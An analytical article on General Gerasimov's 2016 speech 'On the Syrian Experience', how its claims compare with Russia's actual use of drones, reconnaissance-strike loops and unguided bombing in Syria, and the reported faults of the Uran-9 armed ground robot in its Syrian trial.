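# Valery Gerasimov's 2016 article "On the Syrian Experience" and Russia's drones and ground robots in Syria

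## What the 2016 article says about Syria, and what it does not

The Russian weekly *Voenno-Promyshlennyi Kurier* (Military-Industrial Courier) published "On the Syrian Experience" (*Po opytu Sirii*) by General Valery Gerasimov, Chief of Russia's General Staff, in March 2016, about five months after Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria. Most of the article is about "hybrid" methods, by which Gerasimov means political, economic, information and other non-military measures backed by military force, and how Russia should organise its defence against them. In Syria, Russian forces also flew drones, tried to cut the time between finding a target and hitting it, and tested ground robots, including an armed vehicle called the Uran-9. The detailed official statements about these activities date from 2017 and later.

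*General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov* (Thomas, 2019), a study for the American research corporation MITRE, traces the general's career. Gerasimov was born in Kazan in 1955, rose through tank and motorised-rifle units, served in Chechnya and later commanded the Leningrad, Moscow and Central military districts. In November 2012 he became Chief of the General Staff and First Deputy Defence Minister.

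Russia's campaign in Syria began on 30 September 2015. That day the Kremlin announced that President Bashar al-Assad had written to Vladimir Putin, and Russian aircraft made their first strikes. In *Neprocenjivo borbeno iskustvo* ("Priceless Combat Experience"), an article in the Serbian defence ministry's magazine, Kurakin (2019) calls the campaign the first time modern Russia's soldiers had fought outside the former Soviet Union. It was mainly an air operation. Using Russian press figures, the Armenian newspaper Azg counted 669 combat sorties by 16 October 2015 and more than 9,000 by 14 March 2016.

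### One speech, two titles

The article began as a speech Gerasimov gave on 27 February 2016 to the Academy of Military Sciences, a society of Russian military scholars that the Chief of the General Staff addresses every year. The newspaper VPK published it in No. 9 (624), dated 9 March. The Academy's journal printed it in No. 2 for 2016 under a much longer title, which doesn't mention Syria and is about organising Russia's defence when the enemy uses "traditional" and "hybrid" methods of war.

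*Was bleibt von der „Gerasimov-Doktrin“?* (Bilban and Grininger, 2019), a comparison of the chiefs' speeches published by Austria's National Defence Academy, treats the VPK text as an adapted version and quotes the journal text in German. Within weeks of the VPK text's publication, Palacios (2016), a lieutenant colonel in the Spanish infantry with a doctorate in political science, translated long passages of it into Spanish in *La doctrina Gerasimov*. Thomas summarised the journal text in English. The rest of this section relies on those extracts and summaries.

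Bilban and Grininger describe the speech as chiefly about military lessons from Syria. But Thomas divides it into four parts, only one of which concerns Syria directly, and that part is about diplomacy. The quoted passages fit Thomas's description better.

### The argument

Gerasimov argues that because borders have weakened and communications have spread, states increasingly settle disputes by putting non-military measures first and keeping military force in support. He calls these "hybrid methods" and concludes that some mixture of them with traditional methods is now found in every armed conflict. Palacios cautions that in Russian military vocabulary an "armed conflict" is a clash of limited scope, so the claim does not strictly extend to regional or large-scale war.

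Gerasimov also uses the word "hybrid" differently from his Western readers. Frank Hoffman, the American theorist whom Palacios credits with the concept, used it for a blend of conventional forces, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime. Gerasimov uses it for what goes beyond ordinary military methods. In Palacios's reading, Gerasimov nearly equates it with subversion.

Gerasimov then gives Syria as an example of a hybrid war. In the passage that Bilban and Grininger quote, he says that disputes inside the country first turned into armed risings by the opposition, which foreign instructors helped to organise. Terrorist groups, supplied and directed from abroad, then joined the fight against government troops. The passage covers what Gerasimov thinks outsiders did to Syria and does not mention Russia's own operation.

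Gerasimov sees the "colour revolution" as the main instrument of such a war. The term first described mostly bloodless changes of government in post-Soviet states, but he extends it to the Arab uprisings and defines every case as essentially a coup organised from abroad. In his account, mass persuasion makes a population readier to protest, the movement spreads, and the government falls. He contrasts this with regular military action, whose consequences a commander can in principle foresee. He says a state under hybrid attack slides into chaos and economic collapse, followed by sectarian killing, crime and uncontrolled migration. In the extracts, he asserts that outsiders organised the Syrian uprising but gives no evidence. Thomas regards the talk of colour revolutions as a way of drawing attention away from Russia's own seizures of territory.

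In a short passage on information warfare, Gerasimov calls it the essential element of hybrid methods and says that falsifying events and restricting the media can have effects comparable to those of a mass use of troops.

Gerasimov also spoke about the Syrian ceasefire, which was due to begin on the day of the speech. According to Thomas, he told the Academy that only Russia and the United States could stop the war, whatever their differences, and that the two had exchanged information in preparation.

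Gerasimov argues that because the threat is only partly military, the army cannot meet it alone and nearly every state body has to share in defence. Forty-nine state bodies had worked on the Defence Plan for 2016–2020. Federal agencies, regional administrations and local councils were to take part in territorial defence, in which soldiers and civil authorities together protect sites and services inside the country. Its expected opponents were foreign private companies, special-operations groups and terrorist organisations. Palacios doubted how much substance these plans had, since he found few open Russian publications on territorial defence and more interest in it in Belarus and Ukraine.

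Gerasimov asked the scholars in the hall for ways to bring both the military and the civilian parts of territorial defence into action within days or even hours. He also wanted new forms of strategic operation, better means of fighting in space and in the information domain, and requirements for future weapons and command systems.

### High technology, without the details

Palacios quotes two of Gerasimov's sentences on weapons. In one, Gerasimov says Syria has confirmed that hybrid war requires high-technology arms. In the other, he says armed forces are effective if they can do their job with the least possible use of the military component. He names no system, and Palacios notes the lack of detail.

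Palacios compares the claim with an American debate of the mid-2000s over whether expensive weapons still made sense for an army that mostly fought insurgents. The idea of hybrid war helped justify them, because an army might face regular and irregular enemies at once. Gerasimov reaches a similar conclusion ten years later. On this reading, Gerasimov's sentence about Syria is an argument for continued spending, and it cannot be tested without knowing which weapons he meant.

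*Gerasimov Calls for New Strategy to Counter Color Revolution*, a report on the meeting in the Washington-based Jamestown Foundation's Eurasia Daily Monitor, gives slightly more detail. Gerasimov framed his remarks with a "high-tech" concept of war that he described as foreign and already well established. It involves "non-contact" action against enemy forces from a distance, using precise long-range systems in the air, at sea and in space. The most specific description of advanced weapons in any of these accounts therefore concerns other countries' practice, although Gerasimov added that Russian defence planning now took account of the trend.

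None of the accounts mentions drones, ground robots or the reconnaissance-strike loop, which links sensors, a command post and precision weapons or aircraft so that they can hit a target soon after finding it. This is weak evidence, because a summary could leave out a passing mention in the Russian text. Still, Bilban and Grininger listed the topics of the speeches year by year. For 2016 they list new technologies, precision weapons and non-contact combat, and for 2017 they include robots and unmanned aircraft.

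The gap is odd because the General Staff's interest in robots predated the Syrian campaign and came at least in part from watching the Americans. Gerasimov's predecessor, Nikolai Makarov, had told the Academy about artificial intelligence and robotic weapon systems in 2010. Gerasimov's speech of January 2013 forecast robots on the battlefield. Thomas lists robotics among the trends in warfare that the speech covered, and one of its six charts showed the development of robotic systems in the United States Air Force. Gerasimov returned to the subject in 2014, asking for special attention to robotics.

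### When each Syrian theme appeared

Gerasimov's later statements attach these technologies to Syria one by one:

- **4 March 2017.** In his yearly speech robots and unmanned aircraft return as topics, according to Bilban and Grininger, and he again presents Syria as a hybrid war waged by the West.
- **7 November 2017.** He tells the Defence Ministry's board that Syrian combat has speeded up work on new ways of fighting, above all with precision weapons, as reported in Interfax's *Syrian experience enables Russian army to master new forms of combat operations*.
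- **December 2017.** In the journal *Military Thought* he links reconnaissance-strike loops to the campaign, and in a newspaper interview on 27 December he links drones to those loops; Thomas covers both.
- **24 March 2018.** He describes to the Academy an automated system for shortening the time from reconnaissance to strike.
- **2 March 2019.** He draws from Syria a "strategy of limited actions" and names military robots, drones especially, as one direction in which strategy should develop.

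The 2019 strategy comes closest to a general theory of the Syrian operation. As Johnson (2019) explains in *General Gerasimov on the Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy*, a review for the NATO Defense College, it calls for Russia to send abroad a self-contained force, built around whichever service suits the case, to defend or advance its interests. Russia deploys the force covertly, seeks information superiority, and aims to link intelligence, command and weapons closely enough to strike chosen targets in near-real time. In Syria the leading service was the Aerospace Forces. *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria* (Thomas, 2020) notes that they carried out the largest share of the missions.

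Johnson sees little new in this. Russia's published military doctrines had allowed for forces beyond its borders since at least 2000, and Moscow had already sent troops to Angola, Afghanistan, Georgia and Ukraine. He grants that an expedition to a distant country demands more of an army than an operation in a neighboring one, which may be why the General Staff gave the Syrian operation its own label.

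Gerasimov is sometimes said to have called Syria the "prototype" of a new generation of war, but the remark does not appear in Thomas's survey of his speeches and interviews up to March 2019. Without a date or an original source, it cannot show what he thought in 2016 or whose weapons he meant. He did call Syria an example of hybrid war in 2016 and 2017, and both times he attributed the hybrid methods to the West.

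### How the article was read

Western readers were already arguing about Gerasimov when the 2016 speech reached them. *Gerasimov* (Bilban, Grininger and Steppan, 2019), the opening chapter of the same Austrian volume, traces how that argument began. VPK had printed his 2013 speech to little notice abroad. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, analysts looked for a Russian text that might explain the operation. In April the Latvian researcher Jānis Bērziņš tied the 2013 speech to Ukraine. That July the British historian Mark Galeotti posted an English translation on his blog, with comments, and called its contents the "Gerasimov Doctrine".

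Analysts had grounds for connecting Gerasimov's ideas to Russia's actions in Ukraine. He had described using political, economic, information and humanitarian measures together with a population's potential for protest, and the Swedish analysts Gudrun Persson and Carolina Vendil Pallin argued in 2014 that Russia had applied all of these in Ukraine. The journalist Paul Goble saw an "amazingly precise implementation" of Gerasimov's ideas. Monaghan (2016) observes in *The ‘War’ in Russia’s ‘Hybrid Warfare’* that some commentators thought the article prophetic.

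The objections are stronger. Gerasimov spoke ten months before the Maidan protests that began Ukraine's crisis, when he had been in his post for only a few months. Bilban and Grininger find many of his themes in speeches his predecessors gave between 2003 and 2012. They add that his talk to scholars was not binding, unlike the Military Doctrine Russia adopted in 2014, which contains some of the same ideas and does bind its commanders. Galeotti himself recanted, first in a 2017 preface to his blog post and then in print in March 2018. He explained that he had only wanted "a snappy title".

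Palacios read the 2016 speech as a possible sequel to Gerasimov's 2013 text and found that the emphasis had changed more than the principles. He thought Gerasimov was again describing contemporary conflict in general rather than setting out a way for Russia to fight. Palacios suspected that Gerasimov knew how closely the West would read him and deliberately played with the word "hybrid" to mark it as a Western invention. Thomas likewise observes that Gerasimov speaks of hybrid war only when discussing the West.

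Eurasia Daily Monitor took the speech to confirm that Russia had no hybrid doctrine. But according to the same report, the General Staff concluded that other powers were ahead in hybrid approaches and that Russia had to catch up, with "soft power" instruments of its own, which were among the tools the doctrine was supposed to contain. Roger McDermott, an analyst at the foundation that publishes the Monitor, argued in 2016 that Gerasimov's 2013 article had little to do with hybrid warfare.

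The label "Gerasimov Doctrine" remained in use after its author apologized for it. *A New Version of the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'?* (Felgenhauer, 2019) applied it, with a question mark, to the speech on limited actions. As late as September 2025, Sokov retraced how the notion of hybrid war emerged and how views of it had changed, in *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare in the Time of a Systemic Political-Military Transition*.

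## Drones and faster targeting in Syria

A reconnaissance-strike loop begins when a drone, aircraft, satellite, ground robot or soldier detects a possible target. An operator identifies it, determines its coordinates and sends them to a command post, where an officer decides whether to attack and with which weapon. After the aircraft or missile strikes, someone checks the damage. If the strike missed, the process starts again.

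Much of the delay comes from passing information from one person to the next. An observer may read a position off a map and report it by voice. The report may then pass through several headquarters before it reaches someone who controls an aircraft, which may still be on the ground. After the strike, commanders may wait hours for new photographs. A drone can help locate the target and check the result, but it doesn't speed up the decision to strike. It can stay over one place, give its operator coordinates from what the camera sees, and send live video before and after the bomb falls.

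A reconnaissance-fire loop follows the same steps with artillery. Kofman (2020), in *Syria and the Russian Armed Forces*, describes it as a tactical loop that uses guns and rocket launchers, while the reconnaissance-strike loop uses precision weapons at greater depth. Military thinkers conceived both in the late Soviet period. McDermott (2021), in *Russia's Entry to Sixth-Generation Warfare*, traces Russian ideas about high-precision warfare to Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov and his "revolution in military affairs".

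### A Syrian strike, step by step

Anton Lavrov, a Russian military observer for the newspaper Izvestia, describes a typical attack in his chapter of *Russia's War in Syria* (Hamilton, Miller and Stein, 2020). A forward air controller, who directs aircraft from the front line, uses Strelets, a Russian reconnaissance, command and communications system, to determine the exact satellite coordinates of a stationary target. An automated link sends them to an aircraft already on patrol. The aircraft's computer calculates the approach and releases one bomb at the right moment. The controller or a drone then checks the result. If the bomb missed, the pilot makes another pass, which takes five to ten minutes. Some targets took four passes.

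Once the aircraft has the coordinates, the attack takes only a few minutes. That figure excludes the time needed to find the target, identify it and get permission, and it assumes that an aircraft is already in the air nearby. The coordinates could also come from a drone, or from a database that the crew loaded before take-off. Lavrov writes in an earlier study, *The Russian Air Campaign in Syria* (2018), that planners at first chose most targets well in advance, so a strike could be accurate without being a quick response.

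Damage assessment changed more, because drones monitored the strikes in real time and the same aircraft could repeat an attack within five or six minutes. Lavrov calls this close interaction between drones and aircraft completely new for Russian aviation.

### Gerasimov's claims

In 2016 Gerasimov had said only that hybrid war required high-technology arms. On 7 November 2017 he named some. Speaking to the Defence Ministry's board, in the English text published as *Remarks by Chief of General Staff of the Russian Federation* (Gerasimov, 2017), he divided the Syrian strikes into three zones by distance:

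| Zone | Reach | What Gerasimov named |
|---|---|---|
| Near | No figure | Strelets systems working with Su-24M bombers |
| Medium | Up to 500 km | Su-24 bombers and Su-33 fighters with the SVP-24 bombing computer |
| Far | Up to 4,000 km | Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, Tu-22M3 bombers |

Gerasimov said that wide use of reconnaissance-strike systems had made it possible to apply the principle of "one target, one bomb". The English text describes new strike systems as already developed and in use at the tactical level, but Interfax, covering the same session, reported that he said troops were still developing and mastering them.

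He repeated the zones and the principle in his December article in *Military Thought*. In the newspaper interview later that month, he said that 60 to 70 drones were in the air over Syria on an average day, some doing reconnaissance and others jamming enemy electronics. He also conceded that some of the 200 or more weapons and other items tested in Syria had developed faults in combat that earlier trials had missed, but he did not say which items. OE Watch, a publication of the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, translated part of the interview.

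The best-known figures on speed are goals from Gerasimov's speech of 24 March 2018. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?* lists them among five steps that he thought Russia needed to take. An automated reconnaissance system shared by the services should let forces complete fire missions 2 to 2.5 times faster and make targeting 1.5 to 2 times more accurate. Thomas's summary of the printed speech also describes the system as still being developed. Neither account gives a baseline time or error, so the multiples can't be converted into minutes or metres.

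Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a strike came 30 minutes after detection. At 2 to 2.5 times the speed, it would come after 12 to 15 minutes. A pick-up truck driving at 40 km/h would cover 8 to 10 km in that time, instead of 20 km. Faster strikes would hit many more targets that stop for a while, such as a mortar crew, but they would still miss the truck unless a drone followed it and the weapon could adjust to its movement.

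Another report on the speech, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Gerasimov Outlines Russian General Staff's Perspectives on Future Warfare*, warns that a Chief of the General Staff can conveniently play down present weaknesses by talking about future war.

### Counting the drones

Gerasimov's largest number, 1,800 drones in five years, refers to all of Russia's armed forces. He said the armed forces had equipped 38 new units with them. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said in March 2018 that the number of drones had grown from 160 to 1,800 and that Syria had been decisive in developing Russian drones.

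The Syrian campaign cannot have caused most of the increase in Russia's drone fleet, however. Lavrov, in *Russian UAVs in Syria*, puts the fleet at 1,720 in late 2015, when the campaign had barely begun. He attributes the build-up to the 2008 war with Georgia, in which Russia had only a few obsolete drones. In spring 2016, Russia had about 70 drones in Syria.

Most of Russia's drones in Syria were small. The common Orlan-10 weighs 18 kg at take-off, carries up to 5 kg, and can stay up for 14 hours and send live video from 120 km away. A catapult launches it and a parachute brings it down, so it needs no runway. A set of two, with its control station and vehicle, cost about $600,000. The larger Forpost, a Russian version of the Israeli Searcher, weighs 450 kg and has better optics, but Russia had only ten sets of three drones each. Crews used it mainly to observe from a distance as the most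 important targets were struck.

Even the small drones were a large step for the artillery. Lavrov writes that Russia previously had no way to correct artillery fire from the air in real time. The Orlan-10 and the Forpost could both link to automated fire-control systems, and many videos from Syria show them observing gun and rocket fire. From 2017, according to Lavrov's 2020 chapter, Russian forces also tested light drones with lasers that mark a target for the guided Krasnopol shell, which amounted to a fairly complete reconnaissance-fire loop.

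Gerasimov's figure of 60 to 70 drones a day is harder to reconcile with other counts. Lavrov reports 300 drone flights a week during the late-2017 offensive along the Euphrates, or about 43 a day. Lavrov's 2020 chapter gives more than 25,000 drone sorties in four years, about 17 a day, but elsewhere uses the same number for flight hours in three years. Those hours would give each of Gerasimov's 60 to 70 daily drones about 20 minutes in the air. He was probably describing a busy period. His figure is also easy to confuse with a count of air strikes, because The Dupuy Institute's *Russian General Staff Chief Dishes On Military Operations In Syria* cites the same interview for an average of 60 to 70 Russian air strikes a day.

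Kofman believes drones flew more sorties than crewed aircraft. Lavrov's totals are evidence against this, since they include over 45,000 sorties by combat jets alone in the same four years.

### One target, one bomb

According to Interfax, Gerasimov told the November meeting that the mass use of precision weapons was an integral part of all the armed forces' operations. Outside analysts say the campaign relied mostly on unguided bombs. Kofman writes that only a "tiny percentage" of the weapons used in Syria could count as precision-guided. FlightGlobal's report on a RAND study cites one estimate that up to 95 per cent were unguided. Lavrov found that only one in 15 of the ministry's early strike videos clearly showed guided bombs, although the ministry had chosen the videos itself. A few years earlier, the ministry had refused to buy the satellite-guided KAB-500S because of its price.

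The weapons used in Gerasimov's zones are consistent with this. In the far zone, the cruise missiles were guided, but the Tu-22M3s dropped unguided bombs. The naval Su-33s, which he put in the medium zone, used only unguided weapons on 360 strike missions, by Lavrov's count. That is compatible with Gerasimov's wording, since he called the strikes in that zone "comparable" to high-precision weapons.

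His comparison depends on the SVP-24, a system made by the company Gefest that calculates when to release an ordinary bomb. It uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft, but the bomb is unguided after release. Russian pilots flew above 4 km to stay out of reach of shoulder-launched missiles, and Lavrov argues that no sight can be accurate to better than a few dozen metres from that height. Kofman also found the improvement limited. McDermott judges the system more favourably, describing its results as close to those of precision strikes, though not equal to them, and much cheaper.

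Accuracy improved with practice. Lavrov reports that by 2019–2020 Russian crews could reliably hit a single house with unguided bombs, and the newer Su-34 bombers specialised in guided ones. The ministry's own videos still showed misses of 15 to 30 metres. A 500 kg bomb landing that close is effective against most unprotected targets but not against a bunker, and it endangers people in neighbouring buildings.

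Lavrov estimates from ministry statistics that crews dropped one bomb, or less often two, on most targets, which gives some support to Gerasimov's principle. But the first videos show aircraft dropping two to four bombs at once, so the practice took time to establish. The ministry also declared every early strike a success and counted a target as destroyed if a bomb exploded nearby. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how many bombs crews dropped per target than of how many hit.

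A targeting loop can also strike the wrong target accurately if an analyst has misidentified it. In November 2015 Russia sharply increased its strikes on the Islamic State, and its staff struggled to find and check enough targets. On 26 November the ministry published video of an attack on what it called a "militant tent camp". The site was a grain store, with sacks stacked under sailcloth. Near Aleppo, Russian aircraft used guided missiles to hit a water treatment plant that someone had classified as an oil refinery. According to Lavrov, more identification errors have been reliably confirmed from this period than from any other.

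In a passage of the 2016 speech quoted by McDermott, Gerasimov calls Russia's air operations selective and says they struck only military targets. ReliefWeb's *An Assessment of Russia's Rules of Engagement* gives estimates of civilians killed by Russian air strikes ranging from 1,392 to 15,407. The range is too wide to yield an error rate, but even the lowest figure contradicts any implication in Gerasimov's statement that civilians escaped harm. Not all of these deaths resulted from poor aim. Kofman cites evidence that Russian forces deliberately targeted hospitals and other civilian infrastructure in a number of cases.

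### Moving targets and missing armed drones

Russia's targeting loops were weakest against moving enemies, where speed matters most. In December 2016 about 1,000 experienced Islamic State fighters crossed from Iraq with vehicles and weapons, and most joined an attack on Palmyra. Russian aircraft could not stop them, and the city fell. Lavrov blames weak reconnaissance and the aircraft's poor ability to find targets on their own.

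Results improved the following autumn, when Russia concentrated its reconnaissance on the Euphrates valley, kept several Forposts and Orlan-10s constantly on duty, and assigned forward air controllers to most pro-government forces. Aircraft destroyed several small Islamic State units of one or two tanks with armed pick-ups and car bombs, and the ministry released its first videos of strikes on moving tanks. The open desert helped, as did attack helicopters, which at times flew 70 per cent of the missions. In March 2018 Russian aircraft broke up an armoured counterattack in northern Hama, but in 2020 they still had trouble stopping smaller groups. Lavrov calls the inability to hit moving targets the Aerospace Forces' biggest problem. He blames this mostly on a lack of suitable munitions, which a faster data link would not fix.

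An armed drone removes one of the handovers, because the aircraft that finds the target also carries the weapon and can follow a vehicle until the moment of firing. Russia had no such drones in regular use in Syria. Lavrov called this the campaign's one "critical flaw", and noted that the American-led coalition, Israel, Iran and Turkey all had them there. Russian engineers experimented with mounting containers under the Orlan-10 to drop weapons, but its 5 kg load left little room for a useful weapon. In 2019 Russia tested the Orion, a 1.2-tonne strike drone similar to the American Predator. In February and March 2020, Turkey used large numbers of armed drones against Syrian government forces, which made Russia's lack of them obvious.

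### The attack on Hmeimim

Russia's opponents had built armed drones of their own. In early January 2018, 13 homemade aircraft carrying small bombs attacked Russian bases. Lavrov says ten attacked the Hmeimim air base and three attacked the naval base in Tartus, but The Moscow Times' *U.S. Orchestrated Drone Attack on Russian Base in Syria, Defense Ministry Says* (2018) reports that all 13 attacked Hmeimim. Russian forces stopped them without losses, using electronic jamming and the Pantsir short-range air-defence system. Lavrov considers this the first attempt by a non-state armed group to attack with strike drones.

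The Defence Ministry first blamed radical Islamists. In October, Deputy Defence Minister Alexander Fomin accused the United States of coordinating the attack.

Two months before the raid, Gerasimov had told the ministry's board that the Pantsir could repel every type of air attack, including small drones. The system coped with that raid, but others followed, and air-defence crews at first had difficulty detecting such small, slow aircraft. Russia added the Tor-M2 missile system, which was more successful against small drones according to some Russian reports, and built concrete shelters for its aircraft. Anti-aircraft missiles also cost too much to use against cheap homemade drones, and designers began work on a lighter Pantsir with more ammunition.

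Russia also attacked the workshops and stockpiles. According to The War Zone's *Russia Says It Used Precision Guided Munitions In Strikes* (2018), four Russian jets struck what the ministry described as rebel stores of drones and shoulder-launched missiles in Idlib on 4 September 2018. The ministry emphasized that the jets had used guided weapons.

### Who could run a loop, and against whom

The targeting loops worked best where Russian specialists worked alongside capable Syrian troops. Early in 2016, forward air controllers attached to elite units helped them retake ground in northern Latakia, and concentrated air strikes opened the way to two besieged towns north of Aleppo. Around Damascus and in Homs province, where troops were less capable and had less air support, government attacks quickly failed. By late 2017 Russian controllers were with most pro-government forces, but Russian specialists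 were still directing Russian aircraft in support of non-Russian infantry.

The General Staff wanted the practice to spread. According to Thomas, Gerasimov wrote in a December 2017 article that units had to rehearse both kinds of loop in snap inspections. In 2019 the commander of the Western Military District, Aleksandr Zhuravlev, said that training was focused on integrated reconnaissance and strike systems. These statements show what Russian units were practising, but not whether an ordinary brigade could run a loop under fire without the help that the force in Syria had.

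The enemy's weak air defence also made the job easier. In the attack that Lavrov describes, the aircraft patrols until coordinates arrive and may return for a second, third or fourth pass. A pilot can do that only where nobody is likely to shoot the aircraft down. By 2020 Russia had lost one jet in Syria to fire from opposition fighters on the ground, an Su-25 attacking at low altitude in February 2018. Still, fear of shoulder-launched missiles kept Russian aircraft at the heights from which unguided bombs were least accurate.

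Russian drones also flew in fairly safe skies. When Lavrov wrote his drone study, about 18 months into the campaign, Russia had lost at least ten. Most of the wrecks had no bullet or shrapnel holes, and he suspected engine and electronic failures. Some Orlan-10s had flown many times their nominal life of 100 flights. Jamming could also bring down a drone without marking it, so the wrecks alone do not establish why the drones crashed.

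Kofman adds that the Russian military saw Syria as more than a war against a poorly equipped opponent, because American forces operated there every day and Russia could study their aircraft and signals. Lavrov concludes, however, that the campaign gave Russian aviation no experience of air-to-air combat or of fighting sophisticated air defences, and that watching other countries' aircraft could only partly make up for this.

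## The Uran-9 armed robot and its trial in Syria

Russia tested the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, in Syria, where its operators repeatedly lost control of it. They had to command it by radio among houses, which could block the signal, whereas Russia's drones there mostly had a clear line of sight to their operators' antennas.

The Russian equipment maker 766 UPTK developed the Uran-9, and the arms company Kalashnikov Concern later took over the project. Army Technology's *Uran-9* dates its unveiling to an arms show in September 2016, while the trade publisher Jane's, cited in C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to Be Upgraded*, dates it to December 2015. The Uran-9 was therefore either very new to the public or still unknown to it when Gerasimov gave his speech in February 2016.

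### The machine and its operators

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank but has no crew on board. It weighs about 12 tonnes and is five metres long, according to Kohanets's article *From Hype to Humiliation* for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. It carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, up to four Ataka anti-tank missiles and six Shmel rockets, whose thermobaric warheads kill by blast and heat. Its armour stops bullets and shell splinters. The designers meant it to scout and support other units with fire. Russia does not intend it to operate independently, according to *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a 2021 study by Allik, Fahey and colleagues for an Estonian research centre.

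The operators sit in an armoured six-wheeled truck, and another heavy truck brings the robot to the battlefield, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019). Sources differ on what a full set includes. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* lists two robots, a transporter, and a mobile control station, while MilitaryLeak's *Russian Armed Forces to Receive 20 Uran-9 Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle* (2021) lists four robots per command truck.

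Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, writes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) that the Uran-9 was designed to work up to 3 km from its operator, or up to 6 km for a team of robots.

Claims about the Uran-9's autonomy vary. According to Business Insider India, the operator can steer the vehicle by hand or set it on a programmed path, and the turret can find and track targets by itself, but the operator controls the firing. Kohanets goes further and lists a limited ability to engage an enemy without manual direction. Army Guide's *Uran-9 Combat Robots began to enter into service in the Armed Forces* (2019) mentions "the use of artificial intelligence" without saying what for.

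In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army* (2021), Bendett doubted the stronger claims about the Uran-9's autonomy. He said that people routinely described it as able to drive to a target chosen by a human and destroy it, yet all public data on its tests still showed an operator directing it. Following a programmed route is a limited form of autonomy. In practice, operators controlled the Uran-9 remotely in Syria.

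### When was it there?

In early May 2018, shortly before Moscow's Victory Day parade, Deputy Defence Minister Yuri Borisov confirmed that Russia had tested the Uran-9 in Syria. The ministry said that both the Uran-9 and the mine-clearing Uran-6 had performed well there, according to a report by the state agency RIA Novosti quoted in Defense News.

Bendett told Defense News that he knew of only one supposed sighting of the Uran-9 in Syria, a blurry photograph that turned out to show a modified T-55, an old Soviet tank, in government hands. He would have expected Russian news outlets to cover a trial of the vehicle there prominently, since Russians were proud of it, but he said the trial might have taken place in secret.

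By then, A. P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, had already presented the trial's findings to specialists. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that he did so at a conference at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy in St Petersburg on 3–6 April 2018. The ministry was therefore praising the Uran-9 in public a month after one of its institutes had reported that the machine could not perform its tasks. The findings reached a wider public in June. *Advanced military technology in Russia*, a 2021 study by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues for the British institute Chatham House, cites a Russian text that the military blog BMPD posted on 16 June.

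The starting date is less certain. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) says the vehicle went to Syria in May 2017. Military Periscope (2019) places the trial in 2018, as does Lifeboat Foundation's *Russia Deploys Its Uran-9 Combat Robots in Syria* (2019), which adds that photographs and footage surfaced only in late 2019. If the trial began in 2018, there were at most three months to run it, collect the faults and write the paper. That is possible, but 2017 fits better, and the later date may come from the year of the announcement.

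It is also unclear how much fighting the robot did. Anisimov's findings refer to combat missions, but Bendett and colleagues describe a "near-combat setting", and none of the accounts describes the robot engaging an enemy.

None of them quotes Gerasimov on the Uran-9 either. In 2013 he had forecast robots on the battlefield. On 24 March 2018, less than two weeks before the conference, he told the Academy of Military Sciences that the broad use of new weapons, "including robotic ones", would be fundamental to future conflicts. Allik and colleagues quote this passage, a general forecast that names no machine. In December 2017 he had admitted faults in unnamed weapons, which may have included the Uran-9 if its trial was over by then. The public claims of success came from the ministry and industry.

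### Anisimov's findings

Among low-rise buildings, the operators could keep steady control over an average of 300 to 500 metres, a tenth to a sixth of the advertised 3 km. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the advertised figure presumably applied to open ground, and the published findings give no open-ground result. Defence Blog, Bendett and an English version of the findings by the blog btvtinfo (2019) all give 300 to 500 metres and low-rise buildings. Army Recognition printed the range as 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings, which looks like a conversion error.

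The findings also counted individual faults:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Loss of control for up to one minute | 17 |
| Loss of control for up to an hour and a half | 2 |
| Delay in firing the cannon | 6 |
| Failure of the cannon | 1 |
| Fault in the launch circuits of the anti-tank missiles | 8 |
| Failure of the sight's thermal channel | 2 |

None of these accounts gives the number of robots, missions or hours, so the counts don't show how often the robots failed. Nineteen losses of control in a week would be much worse than nineteen in six months.

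The six "delays" are ambiguous too. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* takes them as slow responses to a command to fire, which would suggest a fault in the electronics or the radio link. But the usual Russian word for a delay, *zaderzhka*, is also the ordinary term for a stoppage in a gun, so if Anisimov used it, the cannon may have jammed.

The robot's optical sensors could find and identify targets at no more than 2 km. StrategyPage attributes this to the data link. It says the cameras could pick out people or vehicles at 6 km by day and 3 km at night, but the link often could not carry all the data, which cut the useful range to about 2 km by day and 1 km at night. If StrategyPage is right, the data link largely explains both the short control range and the poor view. Btvtinfo adds that the operators' screens were monochrome and had low resolution. Another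 optical device failed to detect enemy sights and observation equipment, as it was meant to, and produced false signals.

The Uran-9's rollers and suspension springs were unreliable, and the vehicle needed frequent repairs in the field. It also had to stop to shoot accurately, because its weapons and sensors had no stabilisers to keep them on target while the hull pitched over rough ground.

StrategyPage says testing should have caught that last fault before the robot went to Syria. Bendett found a hint of it in a video the ministry had already released. The video showed the robot firing its machine guns while moving but its cannon only when stationary, in a large field with few obstacles.

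### What a lost minute means

Kohanets gives the Uran-9's off-road speed as 15 miles an hour (24 km/h). At that speed, the vehicle would travel 400 metres in a minute if it lost its control link and did not stop. If it was 200 metres from the command truck and driving away when the link failed, it would be 600 metres away after a minute. That is beyond the distance at which the operators could normally control it, and they might have to drive after it to get it back.

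Each of the 17 short breaks lasted at most one minute, and some were probably much shorter. Even in ten seconds, the robot would travel 67 metres, far enough to pass a street corner and for another building to block the signal.

The findings do not record whether the robot stopped when it lost contact. Kohanets lists some limited autonomous functions for loss of contact. Stopping would prevent a runaway but leave a 12-tonne vehicle in the street, where nobody could aim its gun or move it under cover. The robot was out of action during the two long breaks in contact, which lasted up to an hour and a half.

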